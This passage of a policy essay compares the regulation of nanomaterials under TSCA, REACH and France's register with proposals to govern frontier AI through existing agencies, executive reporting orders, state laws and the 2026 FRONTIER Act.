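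Congress changed the review of new chemicals even more. Under the 1976 law, a company could start production if the review period ended without EPA action. Now it must wait until the agency has made a decision about the chemical's risk. If the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order restricting the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. This largely removes the "Catch 22" that Davies had complained of.

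But Congress kept the old definition of a chemical substance, so the stronger review does not apply to a nanoscale form of a listed oxide. The amendments widened the difference in treatment that the EPA's 2008 decision had created. Members of Congress proposed further changes to TSCA in 2026, but changes to the review of new chemicals would not apply to nanoscale forms of listed chemicals unless Congress also changed the definition or wrote a separate provision.

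### France and the European Union

Since 2013, France has required manufacturers, importers and distributors to declare each year any substance they handle in nanoscale form in quantities of at least 100 grams. They file thousands of declarations annually, but that total is not directly comparable with the American 90. One batch of titanium dioxide can produce a declaration from its importer and another from each distributor, and all of them file again the next year. France also requires declarations whether or not a substance has novel properties, and its register includes uses such as cosmetics that TSCA excludes. The French register is better at showing who handles what in a given year. A US report from 2018 can be badly out of date, because the company does not have to report again even if its production grows tenfold. But a French declaration does not restrict a material or establish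 that it is safe.

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has required information specific to nanomaterials since 2020. Under REACH, companies register substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. They must now describe the nanoscale forms within each registration, singly or in sets of similar forms, and supply safety data on them, which can require new tests. The EU also defines nanomaterials by the number of particles, including those inside clumps, so the powder with 0.9 percent of its weight in nanoparticles would count as a nanomaterial. A REACH registration therefore contains much more information than an American notification, but it can cover many forms, so the number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of nanomaterials.

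REACH requires much more than the American rule does, but European regulators have also had trouble getting data. German authorities reviewed the nano provisions after five years, and the OECD collection summarizes their findings. Companies often did not update old registrations because they had no duty to, and the European Chemicals Agency had checked only a few of the registrations that covered nanoscale forms. Companies found the concept of sets of similar forms too complex to apply with certainty, and some of the necessary test methods did not exist. A company that buys a bulk substance and turns it into a nanoscale form does not have to register that form. In mid-2025 the European Commission was preparing a revision of REACH to address some of these problems.

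### What is known about harm

The review *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), by staff of the European Commission and the OECD with a US consultant, finds that some metal and metal oxide nanoparticles are more toxic than larger particles of the same substance, but others are not. Certain nanoparticles can pass from the lungs into the blood, while intact skin seems to be a good barrier. The evidence on exposure remains the weakest. Instruments usually cannot tell manufactured nanoparticles in the environment from natural ones, and there are no field measurements yet to validate the models that predict environmental concentrations.

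Some carbon nanotubes are a clearer danger. In October 2024 the EU classified multiwalled tubes at least 5 micrometers long and 30 nanometers wide as presumed human carcinogens, a category that rests largely on animal evidence. According to the OECD collection, researchers working for a nanotube manufacturer in Austria shredded lithium-ion batteries in a laboratory and detected nanofibers in the air. Workplace concentrations stayed below the limit of 1 microgram per cubic meter that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends, but nobody had yet taken comparable measurements in full-scale recycling plants.

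No large public harm from engineered nanomaterials has come to light. This is evidence against the more alarming early predictions, at least for effects that would appear quickly, but it is weaker evidence about slow diseases. Asbestos cancers typically appear decades after exposure, and few workers have handled nanotubes for that long. A modest rise in lung disease among these workers would also be hard to trace to its cause because records of past exposure are so sparse.

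Even if the harm has been small, TSCA may not be the reason. The EPA's consent orders under the law probably reduced exposure to new carbon nanotubes. But for metals and metal oxides, which make up most of the 90 notifications, the 2017 rule required only paperwork. If those materials have done little damage, it is more likely because they are not very toxic in the forms people encounter, exposures have been low, or companies took precautions for reasons unrelated to the rule.

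## The case for governing AI through existing agencies, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the White House budget office told federal agencies to list the laws under which they could already regulate AI. Only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered in detail, according to *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues from two progressive policy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact. The idea behind the request has lasted, and people who agree on little else want to govern AI through existing laws and regulators, without a new AI statute or agency. The EPA took this route with nanomaterials, but it relied mainly on one statute, whereas AI would fall under dozens.

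### Reasons to start with old laws

Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University make the argument briefly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. They describe AI systems as tools and point out that most areas where people might use them already have a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and onboard equipment, whether or not the equipment contains AI. Its staff already understand aviation, and Corrigan and Daniels think it is easier to teach such specialists how AI works than to teach AI experts about every industry. Agencies can also start immediately, while a new law might take years.

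Consumer lending shows how an existing agency can govern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty applies to lenders using complex algorithms, even if they say their models are too opaque to explain. The bureau did not have to define AI or decide whether a model was new, because the law applies to the decision to refuse credit. It therefore avoided the trouble the EPA had in deciding whether a nanoparticle was a new chemical.

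### Using the powers or holding back

Supporters of using existing law disagree about how much agencies should do with it. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues want agencies to use their powers fully and offer more than 80 recommendations for the White House and for labor, education, housing and financial regulators. They quote Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." But they call new AI legislation vital and turn to existing powers as a stopgap, partly because they do not expect Congress to act soon.

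The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants existing agencies to handle AI so that Washington does not create a new one. Its 2023 paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argued that a new agency makes sense only if it brings together expertise that the government lacks. AI has a common technical core, but judging its risks in policing takes different knowledge from judging them in music, and dozens of agencies already have that knowledge. An agency for all uses of AI would regulate the whole economy. R Street also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The leading AI companies would help design the first rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs.

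The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, written in 2025, goes further and recommends "strategic forbearance", in which agencies would enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products but hold off on rules for AI until they had better evidence. The center considers the lending rule a mismatch between old law and new technology because it discourages lenders from using opaque models, even when those models predict repayment better.

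Its case for waiting rests on option value. As a made-up example, suppose a technology has a one in four chance of being dangerous, and a rule that costs 10 would prevent 30 of harm if it is. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 30/4 − 10, or −2.5. If waiting a year reveals whether the technology is dangerous, the regulator can adopt the rule only when it is needed, for an expected value of (20 − h)/4, where h is the preventable harm that occurs during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile if h is small. But if the regulator learns nothing during the year, adopting the rule still has an expected value of −2.5, and the regulator may never act. If the harm is sudden and irreversible, h could be the full 30.

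The center's main precedent, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, barred most passenger-safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The Federal Aviation Administration still licensed and oversaw every launch, so it kept receiving information about the industry. With nanomaterials, the EPA spent years trying to find out what companies were making. The precedent therefore supports delaying rules only where regulators can monitor the industry in the meantime.

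Old laws can also restrict AI needlessly. The center points out that pilots must hold medical certificates and that federal standards require car brakes to be operated by foot. General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in January 2018, and regulators took 15 months just to seek comment on the request. The company withdrew it in 2020. Agencies that rely on existing law will therefore have to loosen some rules as well as enforce others.

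### Models without a sector

A bank examiner can ask how a lender's model treats applicants, but has no reason, and probably no authority, to ask whether the general-purpose model underneath can write malware or help someone make a pathogen. A model has those abilities before anyone puts it to a particular use, and its developer's decisions about training and safeguards affect every later use.

Corrigan and Daniels acknowledge in the Council on Foreign Relations article that some applications probably fall outside existing powers, and that many agencies need more technical staff and new testing methods. The gap in existing powers is larger for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the risk can arise before an application exists to regulate. R Street notes that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software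 and computers, and considers this a strength of the American system.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, draws the opposite conclusion. In 2020 he and two colleagues proposed a new agency for digital platforms, and in 2023 he made a similar case for AI. He argues that Congress built the existing agencies for an industrial economy and that their procedures are too slow for software. A dedicated agency would identify risks, have industry help draft enforceable standards, and revise them as the technology changed. R Street's argument about expertise answers this well for uses such as lending or aviation. It is weaker for frontier models, where evaluators need the common technical knowledge that R Street agrees an agency could usefully gather in one place. Industry could still capture such an agency, especially if it helps write the standards.

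In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an old power, export controls, to forbid Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes the government as caught by surprise and scrambling to use powers that might not withstand a legal challenge, with no due process for the company. Existing law can therefore stop a frontier model, at least for a time, but export controls gave the government no routine way to learn about the danger beforehand.

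### Narrower readings of old statutes

Two Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for agencies to claim new powers under old laws. In one of them, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that the EPA could not use a provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency claiming a power of such economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, and a vague or seldom-used provision is not enough. Courts would probably apply the same requirement to a regulator that used an old consumer law to license frontier models.

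*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects ordinary disputes over what a statute means. It ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, though they must still respect any discretion that Congress has given the agency. A court reviewing the EPA's 2008 position on nanomaterials would now decide for itself whether "molecular identity" includes particle size, and could read the law more broadly or more narrowly than the agency did.

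Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues published their recommendations shortly before *Loper Bright*. They expected the Court to weaken or end *Chevron*, and they acknowledged that they had not assessed the litigation risk of each proposal. Corrigan and Daniels, writing after the decision, thought the ruling might even favor using existing powers, since a new regulatory process would also face lawsuits. Their argument is plausible for the aviation agency, which has an explicit duty to set standards for aircraft equipment, but much less convincing for general-purpose models, which no comparable statute mentions. A new law could supply the clear authorization that courts now demand, though it would also face legal challenges.

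### Reports on large training runs

The closest AI counterpart to the EPA's 2017 reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used the act to survey defense suppliers. On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used it to require companies training the largest AI models to report their plans, security measures, safety test results, and who held the models' weights (the numbers that training produces).

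Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. By public estimates, every model released by then was below it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

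Companies also had to report computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so a month would be more realistic.

The Biden administration said in January 2024 that it was using the act to compel reports. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months, and then to answer the department's follow-up questions. The department estimated that the rule would affect at most 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it.

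Under both the EPA's rule and the order, the government could ask about a product without first showing that it was dangerous, but a report did not give the government power to stop anything. Both used a simple quantity to decide who was covered. Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do, just as weight is of exposure to nanoparticles, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation.

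The order covered so few companies that officials could probably have named everyone who ought to report, whereas the EPA cannot tell how many nanomaterial makers have ignored its rule. But the order was much easier to undo than the rule. The EPA published its rule eight days before a change of president, and the rule survived with a three-month delay. An agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments before removing a finished rule, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Critics also questioned whether Congress had meant a law about defense supplies to cover commercial AI, but the order ended before any court ruled on that.

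### Law and proposals in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that members had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. In June, however, he had signed an order creating a voluntary program in which developers share certain models with the government for security testing before release.

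California, New York and Illinois have gone further by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, is the first to also require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

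These laws are fairly light. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states have passed modest measures close to what companies already do, while stronger bills have failed. Bullock cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. Bullock also expects trouble with the Illinois audits, because developers will choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be lenient, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them.

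In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal versions of the state requirements with regular assessments by licensed auditors, and it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written, because courts might read its limit on state laws too broadly. Bullock would have accepted a narrower trade, with federal frontier safety rules replacing state rules on the same subjects.

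The next version, the FRONTIER Act, came close to that. Obernolte and Trahan developed it from the larger draft and introduced it on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act would displace new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but not general laws or rules on the use of AI. The act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order. Officials could raise that threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, which could become a problem if smaller training runs start to produce dangerous models.

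The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so it would replace improvised measures like the export controls of June. A new under secretary would run the system inside the Commerce Department, which makes the choice between an existing agency and a new one less stark than Wheeler and R Street suggest.

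LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some AI companies want a stricter law. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for several severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Amodei rejects a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and the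 government could block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026, summarizing Axios reporting).

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had already said in September that safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The charge deserves weight because Anthropic would be helping to write the rules for its own industry and could afford to comply more easily than a start-up. But it is a reason to examine who would bear the costs, and a waiting period could be expensive for the most advanced developers. Leaving safety to developers also gives incumbents plenty of influence over their own standards.

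### Comparisons with nanotechnology

Nobody appears to have proposed the TSCA rules as a template for AI. Writers who compare nanotechnology with AI focus on testing and public engagement, and they do not compare the EPA's reporting rule with Biden's order. The comparison between the rule and the order is based on their similar design.

Microsoft commissioned studies of how other fields evaluate risky technologies, including one on nanotechnology by J. Dionne. In an August 2025 white paper that drew on these studies, the company argued for testing AI in the context of its use, because the risks of a general-purpose technology depend heavily on what people do with it. This fits the existing-agency approach, since most agencies' authority starts when a technology is put to a particular use. It may also suit Microsoft, which supplies AI to other businesses, if it shifts some of the testing to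 customers. Testing in context can show whether a hospital's system gives safe advice, but it would come too late to decide whether a company should release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

In *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University argued that people developing AI should learn from nanotechnology's early efforts to involve the public and a wide range of experts. Congress had encouraged those efforts in a 2003 law on nanotechnology research, which called for public discussions such as citizens' panels. Early engagement can reveal concerns that developers have missed, and it can accompany either existing laws or new ones. But it did not give the EPA the information about products and exposures that the agency needed to regulate nanomaterials.
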